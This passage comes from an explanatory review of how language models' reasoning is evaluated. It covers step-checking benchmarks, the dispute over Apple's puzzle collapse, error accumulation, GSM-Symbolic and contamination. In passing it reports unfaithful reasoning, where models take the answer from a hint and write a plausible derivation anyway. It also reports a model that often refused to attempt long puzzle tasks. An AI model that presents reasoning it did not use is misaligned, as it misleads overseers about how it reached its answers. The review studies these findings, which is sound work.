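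These scores count only final answers, so they don't show whether the models slipped somewhere in a long calculation or gave up and guessed. The same question arises about large Tower of Hanoi puzzles. It is also debatable whether g measures depth, as Koplow and colleagues say it does. The earlier terms don't depend on one another, so the model can evaluate them in any order, and a higher g mostly means more work rather than a longer chain of dependent inferences. The results are strong evidence that these models can't reliably do thousands of small operations in writing, but much weaker evidence about whether they can follow a long argument.

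### Scoring the steps as well as the answer

Another way to catch shortcuts is to check the model's reasoning steps. *LogiNumSynth* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) generates problems that combine logic with arithmetic. A typical rule has the form "if X visits Y, then Y's hunger is 3 times X's coldness minus 9", and the model must work out one person's value for one attribute. After solving the problem, the model lists its steps, naming the rules and facts behind each conclusion. A parser and a small language model, Qwen3-8B, convert the list to a standard format, and a program checks every step. The step score is the share of the generator's intermediate conclusions that the model derived correctly, although a different but fully valid route also gets full marks.

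The team tested 29 models. The table gives the results for four of them, prompted without worked examples. The easy problems are one to three steps deep, the hard ones four to six and the hardest seven to ten, and the arithmetic is also harder in the last two sets. The team tested only the two best models on the hardest set.

| Model | Easy: steps | Easy: answers | Hard: steps | Hard: answers | Hardest: steps | Hardest: answers |
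|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 98.4% | 99.6% | 79.7% | 94.4% | 23.2% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.9% | 99.0% | 76.4% | 92.6% | 12.3% | 38.5% |
| GPT-4o | 77.4% | 92.0% | 5.1% | 38.8% | – | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.0% | 76.8% | 0.9% | 19.2% | – | – |

Some of the difference between step scores and answer scores comes from luck. In one problem, a model calculated an intermediate value as 26,047 instead of 25,913. The last step took the smaller of −69 and a number above two million that depended on the wrong value. The result was −69 either way, so the model got full marks for its answer and 60% for its steps. The problem itself also has a weakness, because its intended solution includes a calculation that doesn't affect the answer. A careful solver would see that the second number must be larger than −69 and would never need its exact value.

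DeepSeek-R1's two-step solution to a five-step problem has a similar cause. LogiNumSynth discards facts and rules that lead to contradictions, but it allows additional routes to the answer, so a problem's labelled depth can be too high. The generator already works out everything that follows from its facts and rules. It could also look for the shortest derivation of the answer and discard any problem where this is shorter than the labelled depth.

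A low step score is poor evidence that a model guessed, because much of the gap between answer and step scores probably has nothing to do with shortcuts. When the prompt included three worked examples, Qwen3-1.7B's step score on the easy problems rose from 13.0% to 31.5%, while its answer score rose only from 76.8% to 80.6%. The model seems to have learned from the examples mainly how to present its steps. In another case, a model found every intermediate value correctly but left one fact off its list. The omission invalidated that step and a later one that relied on it, so the model lost half its marks.

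A high step score can overstate how well a model reasoned, because the steps it writes may not be the ones that led to its answer. In Liu and colleagues' test, the list of steps comes after the solution, so it is a summary and may be tidier than the actual reasoning. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) describes models that take the answer from a hint and still write a plausible derivation. It identifies these cases by removing the hint and checking whether the answer becomes wrong.

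*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) found a related effect in models trained on calculations such as (a − b) × c. The models were supposed to work out a − b first, but they relied less on that step when the value of c, such as 0, made the final result easy to predict. Written steps may therefore be least trustworthy in problems that contain a shortcut, where testers most need to rely on them.

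Changing the problem is a more direct check for shortcuts than reading the model's steps. The generator can alter one fact in the middle of the chain and recompute the answer. A model that uses that fact should change its answer to match, and it should keep its original answer when the generator alters a distractor instead.

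## Whether failure on large puzzles is failure to reason

Shortcuts can make a model look better at reasoning than it is, while very long problems may make it look worse, because one mistake in hundreds of steps spoils the answer. The best-known dispute about this began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested reasoning models on four puzzles, which the models solved at small sizes but never at large ones. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalises beyond a certain level of complexity. Critics replied within days, and the team later revised the paper and answered them in an appendix.

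### Four puzzles and a collapse

In the Tower of Hanoi, N disks of different sizes are stacked on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This requires moving the N − 1 smaller disks to the second peg, moving the largest to the third, and then moving the smaller disks on top of it. The smallest possible number of moves is therefore M(N) = 2M(N − 1) + 1, which equals 2^N − 1. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

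The other three puzzles grow more slowly:

- In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue checkers stand in a row with one gap between the colours. They swap sides by sliding forward into the gap or jumping over one checker of the other colour. This takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves, or 24 when N = 4.
- In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents share a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat has two seats for up to three pairs and three seats for more. Three pairs need 11 crossings.
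- In Blocks World, the player rearranges N blocks from two stacks into one stack in a given order. The number of moves is roughly proportional to N.

Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The first of each pair reasons at length and the second doesn't. They also ran o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. They collected 25 replies per model at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per reply. A simulator played through each list of moves and accepted it only if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal. The solution didn't have to be the shortest.

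On small puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and wrote less. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds scored zero. The pattern was the same when the team gave the ordinary models extra attempts so that both kinds used the same total number of tokens.

The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, until they neared the size at which their accuracy collapsed. They then began to write less, although most replies were far below the token limit. The drop in length was largest in o3-mini and smallest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, the models still collapsed at about the same sizes when the prompt included a solution algorithm.

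The argument from these results to a limit on reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The prompt gives all the rules, so a model that can reason has everything it needs.
2. A larger N makes a puzzle harder without changing its logic.
3. The models had enough tokens to write out the answer.
4. Therefore, a fall to zero as N grows shows a limit on the models' ability to reason.

### Puzzles with no solution

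A model can have all the rules and still fail because the puzzle has no solution. Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that River Crossing is unsolvable with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat. The first version of Apple's paper included such puzzles and counted every reply to them as a failure.

Lawsen's comment is an odd source, because the language model Claude Opus wrote most of it, and The Decoder later reported that Lawsen had meant it as a joke and that it was full of errors. But the impossibility is an established mathematical result. A two-seat boat can carry at most three pairs across and a three-seat boat at most five, while a boat with four or more seats can carry any number. Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, made the same objection as Lawsen in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025).

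In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs because, they said, larger puzzles need a bigger boat, which changes the structure of the problem. They also pointed out that the removal barely affects their findings, since most of the models already failed with three pairs.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first illegal move at the fourth of the 11 crossings. Neither a token limit nor the difficulty of writing a long list of moves can explain an error so early in such a short solution. In one of its chains of thought about a puzzle with only two pairs, both actors had crossed and both agents were still on the other bank. This position is legal, but the model treated it as a problem.

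However, not every reasoning model of the time failed this way. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions of River Crossing, ten times each. Gemini had little trouble with two-seat boats, the setting in which the models in Apple's study had failed with three pairs.

### Large but easy, small but hard

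Gemini 2.5 Pro also reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. It did worst with five pairs and three seats. This is because the larger puzzle can be solved by repeating one routine, in which two pairs cross together and one pair brings the boat back. Every actor stays with the right agent throughout, so the rule is never broken, and everybody is across after 197 crossings. With three seats, two pairs don't fit in the boat, so this routine isn't possible, and five is the largest number of pairs that can get across.

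The results of Dellibarda Varela and colleagues show that the number of pairs, N, is by itself a poor measure of difficulty in River Crossing. Their comparison changes the number of seats as well as the number of pairs, but so does Apple's, which uses two seats for up to three pairs and three seats for more. They liken the five-pair puzzle to a phase transition, a narrow hard region with easier problems on either side. That can't be quite right for a three-seat boat, since puzzles with more than five pairs are impossible.

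The number of moves is no better for comparing difficulty across puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed the 11-move River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few of them in training. They therefore use N only to compare sizes of the same puzzle. This restriction is reasonable, but their explanation implies that familiarity affects the scores even though the prompt states all the rules.

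Lawsen quotes the Blocks World prompt as asking for the minimum sequence of moves, but the scoring program accepted any sequence that worked. In general, a good solution to a Blocks World problem is easy to find, but finding the shortest one is NP-hard, so a model that followed the instruction may have attempted a much harder task than the one it was scored on. The revised paper prints the prompt without the word "minimum".

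### Whether the models had room to answer

One move in the Tower of Hanoi, written in the required format, takes about ten tokens. A complete list therefore takes about

10 × (2^N − 1) tokens.

A 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the limit of 64,000, but 13 disks take about 82,000, 15 take about 328,000, and 20 take more than ten million. No model could have scored above zero on puzzles with more than 12 disks, however well it reasoned, and the revised paper leaves them out.

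However, the reasoning models were already failing at seven or eight disks, where the full list of moves takes only 1,270 or 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that this is well below the token limit and suggests that the models stop early because they predict that the full list would be too long.

Chan reran the experiment and found some evidence for this. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task would take too many tokens to do by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then wrote a wrong list of moves without reasoning about it. The newer Claude Opus 4 often refused to try. This offers an ordinary explanation for the shrinking effort that puzzled Shojaee and colleagues. They scored only replies in the requested format, so refusals presumably didn't count, but a careless list at the end of a sensible explanation did.

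The length of the move list doesn't explain all the results. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255 (elsewhere in the appendix, the team puts it at about 50), long before the list became too long. The team also saw effort shrink in most of the combinations of model and puzzle it tested, including some with short solutions.

A more direct test is to ask for fewer moves at a time. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write only the next few moves, then sent a new request starting from the resulting position. Each reply was short, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, and began to struggle at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but got stuck in loops.

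In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1 to a simulator. The simulator blocked illegal moves and reported the position after each legal one, so the models didn't have to keep track of the disks. Their accuracy collapsed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote the whole solution at once, again because they kept returning to earlier positions. The team ran each setting only once, so the exact sizes are unreliable.

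These experiments make it unlikely that reply length was the main cause of failure at eight disks. But they also change the task, because a model that starts from the middle has to work out from the position which part of the solution it has reached, whereas a model that writes the whole list can continue a pattern. The model also still has to get all 255 moves right, however they are divided up.

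### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, regardless of what happened before, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of writing a perfect list of n moves is pⁿ. The table gives this chance for two values of p.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
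| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically zero | 2% |

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would seem to fail suddenly at about eight disks, even though its accuracy per move stays the same. The fall looks especially abrupt because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. If p is the accuracy per move, the model succeeds half the time on puzzles of ln 0.5 / ln p moves, which is 69 moves at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore lets the model write ten times as many moves, which is enough for only about three more disks.

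If half of all attempts at eight disks have gone wrong by move 40, then p, the chance of getting each move right, is about 98.3%, and only 1.2% of attempts would get through all 255 moves. A first error around move 40 is therefore what a small chance of error on each move would produce, though it is still good evidence that the token limit did not cause the failure.

But a constant error rate doesn't fit all of Apple's data. The same 98.3% would give a score of only 58% on five disks, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect. Claude also sometimes got past move 100 with ten disks, but failed before move 50 with twelve. Its error rate must have risen with the size of the puzzle, or it must have changed its method, for example by writing out the list without reasoning about it, as Chan observed.

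Some critics blamed the collapse on random sampling. A model normally draws each token at random, favouring likelier ones, so a long answer gives it many chances to draw a bad one. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by setting DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero, which makes it always take the likeliest token. The collapse still happened, and slightly earlier. With eight disks, R1 scored 18.2% with random sampling and about zero without it. So sampling wasn't the main cause, but errors can accumulate without it because the likeliest token may be wrong.

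Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested the accumulation of errors more carefully. They always used ten disks and asked for only the first c moves, so they could vary the length of the answer without changing the puzzle. They numbered the disks in random order, which made memorised solutions useless, and gave the models a rule for which disk to move at each step. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 still became less accurate as c increased.

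The formula pⁿ fitted their results badly, because errors at different points in an answer aren't independent. They propose instead that small inaccuracies in how a model attends to earlier tokens build up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula has two parameters: r, a noise rate, and q, roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete seriously with the right one. When q = 2, it simplifies to

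accuracy(c) = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

This curve stays high for longer than pⁿ and then drops faster. If both give 50% at 100 moves, pⁿ predicts 71% at 50 moves and 25% at 200, whereas the new formula predicts 94% and 16%. The new formula is closer to Apple's results, in which near-perfect scores are followed by a steep fall.

Raju and Netrapalli take the good fit as evidence that accumulated noise, not a failure of reasoning, causes the collapse. The fit alone is weak evidence, since other mechanisms could produce a similar curve. The design of the experiment is more persuasive, because the models' accuracy still fell when the rule was supplied and the puzzle was fixed, which left them very little to work out.

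### Planning and execution

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separate two abilities that the Tower of Hanoi mixes. Planning is deciding which steps to take and in what order. Execution is carrying them out. They designed a task that needs only execution, by giving the model both the plan and the facts. Here is a small example of the same kind:

> apple = 12, chair = −40, river = 7.
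>
> Start from 0. Add apple, then river, then chair. What is the total?

The model looks up each word and adds its number to the running total, which goes from 12 to 19 to −21. This requires no planning or discovery. When the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested had to give each new total immediately, without written reasoning, almost all were nearly perfect on the first addition, but even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 additions.

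Their accuracy on each addition also got worse as the conversation went on. To find out why, the team replaced the models' earlier answers with a chosen share of wrong ones. The models made more new errors when the conversation contained more errors, and very large models were affected too. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Qwen3 models in thinking mode didn't show it. Self-conditioning also can't explain the first wrong move in a Tower of Hanoi list, unless the model had already made mistakes in its chain of thought.

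The team then measured how many additions a reasoning model could do in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 did 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, these figures would imply about 99.99% accuracy per addition for GPT-5 and 99.81% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points per addition would then account for an 18-fold difference in the number of additions.

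These results show that a model can fail a long task that requires no planning, so failure on a long task doesn't by itself show that a model can't plan. But they don't show that execution was the problem in Apple's puzzles. Sinha and colleagues argue that the models must have known the plan for the Tower of Hanoi because they followed it correctly for many moves. This is plausible, but a model could also start correctly by recalling part of a memorised solution. Adding numbers is also less constrained than moving disks, because the order doesn't matter and a model can add them in groups.

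Apple's experiment with supplied algorithms should help to settle the matter, but both sides cite it in support of their view. Giving the models the algorithm didn't help them. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models are bad at following logical steps, while their critics conclude that the models already knew what to do and failed only in doing it. Both sides therefore accept that the models failed at execution, but they disagree about whether execution counts as reasoning.

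The experiment is also less informative for Checker Jumping than for the Tower of Hanoi. The Tower of Hanoi algorithm produces the solution directly, while the Checker Jumping algorithm is a search that tries every possible move and backs up whenever it gets stuck. Carrying out that search by hand takes far more work than writing down the 24 moves of a puzzle with four checkers on each side, so it is not surprising that the instructions didn't help.

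### Where the errors occur

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), from EPFL and Apple, gave models a better strategy for Checker Jumping. The strategy describes the positions from which the puzzle can no longer be solved. Any legal move that avoids them is correct, so no search is necessary. The paper tested o4-mini, GPT-5.2, and the reasoning versions of Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, all without tools.

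Pushkin and Abbé compared three ways of getting a solution. The model could write the whole solution in one reply, write as much as it could and then restart from the position it had reached, or make one move per request with no record of earlier moves. Making one move at a time generally worked best, although GPT-5.2 did better with restarts on larger puzzles. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, and Su and colleagues, had instead found failures when they divided up the task. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Pushkin and Abbé supplied the strategy, so a model could choose the right move from the position alone.

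Testing one move at a time also showed where the errors were. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's errors were spread evenly, and with up to 12 disks it got no move wrong more than 8% of the time. Voting corrects errors of this kind, because if 92% of replies give the right move, the majority in a sample of several replies will almost always be right. Pushkin and Abbé credit Meyerson and colleagues with solving very large Tower of Hanoi puzzles this way in 2025, in a paper whose title refers to a million steps with no errors.

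In Checker Jumping, by contrast, most moves were almost never wrong, but a few were wrong more than half the time for o4-mini with 12 or more checkers of each colour and for GPT-5.2 with 15. Voting makes this worse, because if 60% of replies contain the same wrong move, that move becomes more likely to win as the number of votes grows.

The errors were trivial. The models usually chose the right checker to move and then miscopied the board. In a long row of identical letters, o4-mini tended to leave out an R, and GPT-5.2 tended to add a B. Different models made mistakes at different moves, which suggests that the moves weren't hard in themselves. Pushkin and Abbé think that numbering the checkers might prevent many of these mistakes, though they didn't test this. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the disks are already numbered, most of o4-mini's errors were in choosing the move.

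So a model can score zero on both puzzles for different reasons, and in Checker Jumping it may fail mostly because of the notation. If a test records only whether the whole solution was right, its results don't show why the model failed.

Their own method, LEAD, has the model look ahead when several replies disagree about the next move. The model writes out the next eight moves from both the current position and the one before it, and a vote among these longer continuations decides the move. A mistake often leads to an obvious contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. With LEAD, o4-mini solved Checker Jumping with 13 checkers of each colour, which takes 195 moves, in 76% of runs. GPT-5.2 solved it in every run with 16 of each colour and in 80% of runs with 17, which takes 323 moves. The accuracy of the models in Apple's study had collapsed at around 24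 moves.

The improvement required far more tokens. One solution with 17 checkers of each colour used about 43.5 million, compared with the 64,000 that Apple allowed. Much of the success is also due to the software that divides up the work, counts the votes and carries each position forward, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.2 could write all 323 moves in one reply.

### What the collapse did show

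GPT-5.2 is several generations behind the best models of late 2026, and results for newer models on Apple's puzzles are scarce. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the method to nine adjustable puzzles and again describes a sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. It attributes the collapse to errors that compound as the solution gets longer. The closest evidence on newer models comes from Koplow and colleagues' hidden-formula problems, where GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 almost always failed the longest calculations without code and usually succeeded with it.

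The collapse was therefore real and not mainly caused by the token limit or the impossible puzzles. Reasoning models from the first half of 2025 couldn't reliably write out a few hundred moves where each depends on the last, even when they were given the algorithm and plenty of tokens. That is a serious weakness in any job that requires a model to carry out a long procedure without a program to help it.

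But where the collapse happens depends on the model, the notation and how the work is divided, so the collapse is poor evidence of a fundamental barrier. It is even weaker evidence about whether a model can find a solution in the first place. Chan admits being almost certain to make a mistake in writing out 1,023 moves by hand, and would write a program instead. Most people would probably do no better, though nobody in this dispute tested people under the same conditions.

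The programs that models write are not strong evidence of reasoning either. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens. There were few trials and, more importantly, this program is a standard textbook exercise. As Shojaee and colleagues replied, models have probably seen it many times and may be writing it from memory. Unfamiliar problems are a better test, and the programs that models wrote for Koplow and colleagues are harder to explain as recall.

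The best evidence for a failure to reason in Apple's study comes from its shortest puzzle, the three-pair River Crossing, which takes 11 crossings. A model with 99% accuracy per move would complete it about 90% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually broke the rules by the fourth crossing. It had few moves to write and plenty of room to think, so it most likely couldn't search for a safe sequence and check it against the rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with the same size of boat, which shows that other reasoning models of that year could do this.

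## New instances of familiar problem types

When a model writes a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi, it may be recalling a textbook exercise. Generators are supposed to remove this sort of doubt by producing problems that no model has seen. But a new problem can still be of a very familiar type. Contamination, which is the presence of test problems or close relatives of them in a model's training data, comes in three kinds:

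- The model saw the exact instance. For example, it read the problem about Pim the wumpus word for word.
- The model saw the template. It read the same problem with other words filled in, such as "Every lorp is a fep. No fep is green. Tam is a lorp. Is Tam green?"
- The model practised the problem family. It solved thousands of problems about chains of invented categories, with various lengths and answers, but never this one.

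Generating fresh instances protects a test only against the first kind.

### Why repeats are rare

Suppose a generator decides at random which of n people are friends. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair either is or isn't a friendship, so the number of possible networks is

2^(n(n−1)/2).

Four people can form 64 different friendship networks, and fifty can form about 10^369. Even if we ignore names and count only the patterns of friendship, fifty people can form more than 10^304. The same large network will not come up twice by chance. But PhantomWiki, which puts a network like this in each of its fictional universes, uses the same 50 question templates for all of them, so practice on one universe is good preparation for the next.

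Some families are also much smaller than they look. In a cryptarithm, letters stand for digits, as in AA + B = BCC, whose only solution is 99 + 1 = 100. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) used a generator of addition puzzles with three different letters and found only 27,834 that differed in more than the choice of letters. Of these, 22,672 had exactly one solution. If each is equally likely to be drawn, a repeat becomes more likely than not after about 180 draws. The study therefore listed every puzzle and set aside 500 for testing.

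That generator comes from Reasoning Gym, a library of more than 100 generators. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) write in *REASONING GYM* that no two of its instances are identical, but this can't be true of a family this small.

### When the template is familiar

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) measured how much models gain from seeing reworded test problems. These rewordings were widespread in the training data of the open model Olmo 3, although its developers had tried hard to filter them out. In controlled experiments, training on reworded problems from MuSR, a test based on fictional stories, raised accuracy on MuSR by up to 22 percentage points. Accuracy on a comparison test didn't change, so the models had learned something specific to MuSR.

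One way to detect this is to make a small change that alters the answer. In puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, changing one statement can be enough:

> Ana: "Ben is a knave." Ben: "We are both knights."

If Ben were a knight, Ana would be one too, but then her statement would be false. So Ben is a knave and Ana is a knight. The answer reverses if Ben instead says "We are of different kinds". If he were a knave, Ana's statement would be true, so she would be a knight and his statement would also be true, which a knave's cannot be. So Ben is the knight and Ana is the knave. A model that had memorised the first puzzle would probably get the second one wrong.

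*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) used changes like this to detect memorisation, and *Logic-RL* (2025) used them to compare two training methods. Models that learned by imitating their own correct replies quickly memorised the training puzzles and improved only slightly on new ones. Models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, did much better on new puzzles at the same level of memorisation.

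### School maths with new names and numbers

*GSM-Symbolic*, an altered version of the GSM8K collection of school maths problems, is the best-known test of whether models depend on problems they have seen. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates by replacing the names and numbers with variables. They added conditions to keep the answers sensible, for example by requiring a total to divide evenly. They generated 50 versions of each problem and tested 25 models. The solution takes the same steps in every version, so a model that knows the method should do equally well on all of them.

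Other versions add one or two clauses that lengthen the problem, and some add a clause that looks relevant but isn't. The table gives accuracy for five of the models.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
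| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

With new names and numbers, 22 of the 25 models scored lower than on the original problems, though often only slightly. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original problems had been in the training data, and hypothesised that models imitate reasoning steps from their training instead of reasoning logically.

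Critics replied that many of the drops could be due to chance. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its score on 100 problems has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, so it could score 6 points too high on the originals by luck. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* tested each model's change separately and found that three models did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better. It found weak evidence of a decline for all the models together.

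The new problems may also have had harder arithmetic. In the template that Mirzadeh and colleagues printed, the original problem has 62 toys, but the generator picks a total between 100 and 500. According to an estimate in ICLR Blogposts, the larger numbers would lower Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on this template by 4.5 points even if its reasoning were perfect. The model's overall drop was 5.9 points.

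Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models. They accounted for versions of a problem sharing a template and found a significant change in eight models. They also confirmed that the numbers in the problems were larger across the whole set, and allowing for this made the change insignificant in four of the eight. Only Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B showed a change for which they found no explanation except patterns learned in training. This doesn't show that the other models' training data were clean, because 100 original problems are too few to reliably detect a drop of a few points.

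Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops aren't significant under their critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. They argue that anyone who truly understands a problem will solve it whatever names it uses, so the critics are wrong to treat each answer as a weighted coin toss. This is a reasonable complaint about models whose answers change with the names, but it doesn't support the case for contamination, because a model that is merely erratic should do just as badly on the original problems.

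### The irrelevant clause

Adding irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy by far more than chance could explain. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause mostly didn't help.

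*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their problems with irrelevant clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new clauses, and GPT-5.5 judged whether each one was irrelevant. Only 117 passed. One clause failed because it said an item had been on sale for €12 the month before, and a reader might wonder which price to use. On the full set, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. On the 117 problems that passed, it fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

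GPT-4o was the 2024 version, so progress in models can't explain its recovery. More likely, many of the clauses were ambiguous, and models assumed that a questioner who mentions small kiwis wants them left out. But a language model decided which clauses to keep, so the filter may also have removed some that were tempting but irrelevant. A second model kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the drops were still insignificant.

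Ambiguous wording doesn't explain every error from 2024, either. One problem gives the prices of some school supplies, mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and asks how much Liam should pay now. o1-preview calculated the total using last year's prices.

### Generators as training material

A generator's unlimited supply of problems with checkable answers is as useful for training as it is for testing. SynLogic, the collection of 35 types of logic problem by Liu and colleagues, shows how the training works:

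1. The generator produces a problem.
2. The model writes 16 replies to it.
3. A program gives each reply a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and in the required format, and 0 if not.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that replies like the successful ones become more likely.
5. The cycle starts again with new problems.

Nobody has to write a worked solution, and the problems can get harder as the model improves. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a small model to spell words backwards, starting with three-letter words and moving to longer ones whenever its success rate passed 70%. This model learned faster and ended up more accurate than one that practised all lengths from the start.

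Developers call a generator paired with its scoring program an environment, and public collections of environments have grown quickly. *RLVE* (2025) has 400, and *SCALER* (2026) has 2,739. The 2026 version of *Reasoning Core* supplies 10 million examples for the first stage of training, when a model learns mainly from ordinary text, and another million for later stages.

The paper describes its data as "immune to benchmark contamination" because every instance is new. Stojanovski and colleagues similarly claim that their generators eliminate concerns about memorisation. These claims are true at most of exact instances, because training on these collections gives a model extensive practice on the same families of problems that tests use.

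For SynLogic, Liu and colleagues took some of their problem types from BBEH, a collection of very hard reasoning tasks, and then tested the trained models on BBEH. They checked that no test problem was identical to a training problem. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 25.5%, compared with 17.5% for the standard chat version of the model they started from. The check rules out copied problems as the reason for the gain, but it can't show how much came from practising the same types of problem.

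### What a practised score shows

Practice doesn't invalidate a score. A model that has practised a type of puzzle still has to work out the answer to each new one, just as a person who has practised on thousands of equations still has to solve the next. Practice is also an advantage if a company needs the model for a similar task, such as checking timetables for clashes.

The opposing argument is that people usually run these tests to learn how a model will handle problems nobody prepared it for, and success on a type of puzzle it has practised is weak evidence of that. Practice also makes comparisons unfair, because a model that has practised a type of puzzle can beat one that reasons better in general but has never seen that type.

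Much of the disagreement is about the word "novel". Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal. If new names and numbers are enough to make a goal novel, practised models routinely reason, but if the goal must be of a new type, a new instance of a familiar puzzle tests very little reasoning. Both abilities are worth measuring, but a test of whether a model can reach new types of goal has to include something the model hasn't practised.

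### Held-out families

The most direct approach is to test a model on problem families it was not trained on. Studies that train models on some families and test them on others show how much difference this makes.

*When Domains Interact* (2026) trained models on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles and tested them on all four. Accuracy on the logic test reached about 97% after logic training, but mostly levelled off at around 30% after training in other areas. On the puzzle test, puzzle training brought accuracy to around 30%, and other training barely helped. *PuzzleCraft* (2025) found the same pattern within a single area. It trained models that process both images and text on one of three types of picture puzzle. They improved on that type but did no better, or even worse, on the other two.

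Stojanovski and colleagues had more encouraging results with Qwen2.5-3B, a small model. After it trained on algorithmic problems, its accuracy rose from 23.8% to 52.9% in algebra and from 0.8% to 23.2% in geometry. Some of this may come from learning to format answers so that the scoring program can read them. However, training in any other area changed its score on games by less than one point.

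*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) also found gains in mathematics. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on puzzles, and the model became more likely to solve hard maths problems at least once in several attempts. These studies suggest that practice on puzzles can help with mathematics, while other training does little for a puzzle with its own special rules. One possible reason is that models have already seen a great deal of mathematics in earlier training, and puzzle practice helps them apply it. If so, puzzle scores will depend especially on whether a model has practised that kind of puzzle.

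Models improve more when they train on more families of problems. In SCALER, performance on five outside tests rose steadily as the number of environments grew from 8 to 2,739. He et al. kept the total number of training problems fixed and found that having many types of problem was crucial. New types don't have to be built from scratch. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) combined 50 environments into larger tasks and matched the results of training on 300 separate environments.

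The gains from variety could mean that models learn general skills, such as checking their work, or that with more families in training, at least one is likely to resemble the test. An evaluator would have to measure how similar the held-out families are to the practised ones to distinguish these explanations, since two families with different names may both require searching a grid.

### Greater depth and altered rules

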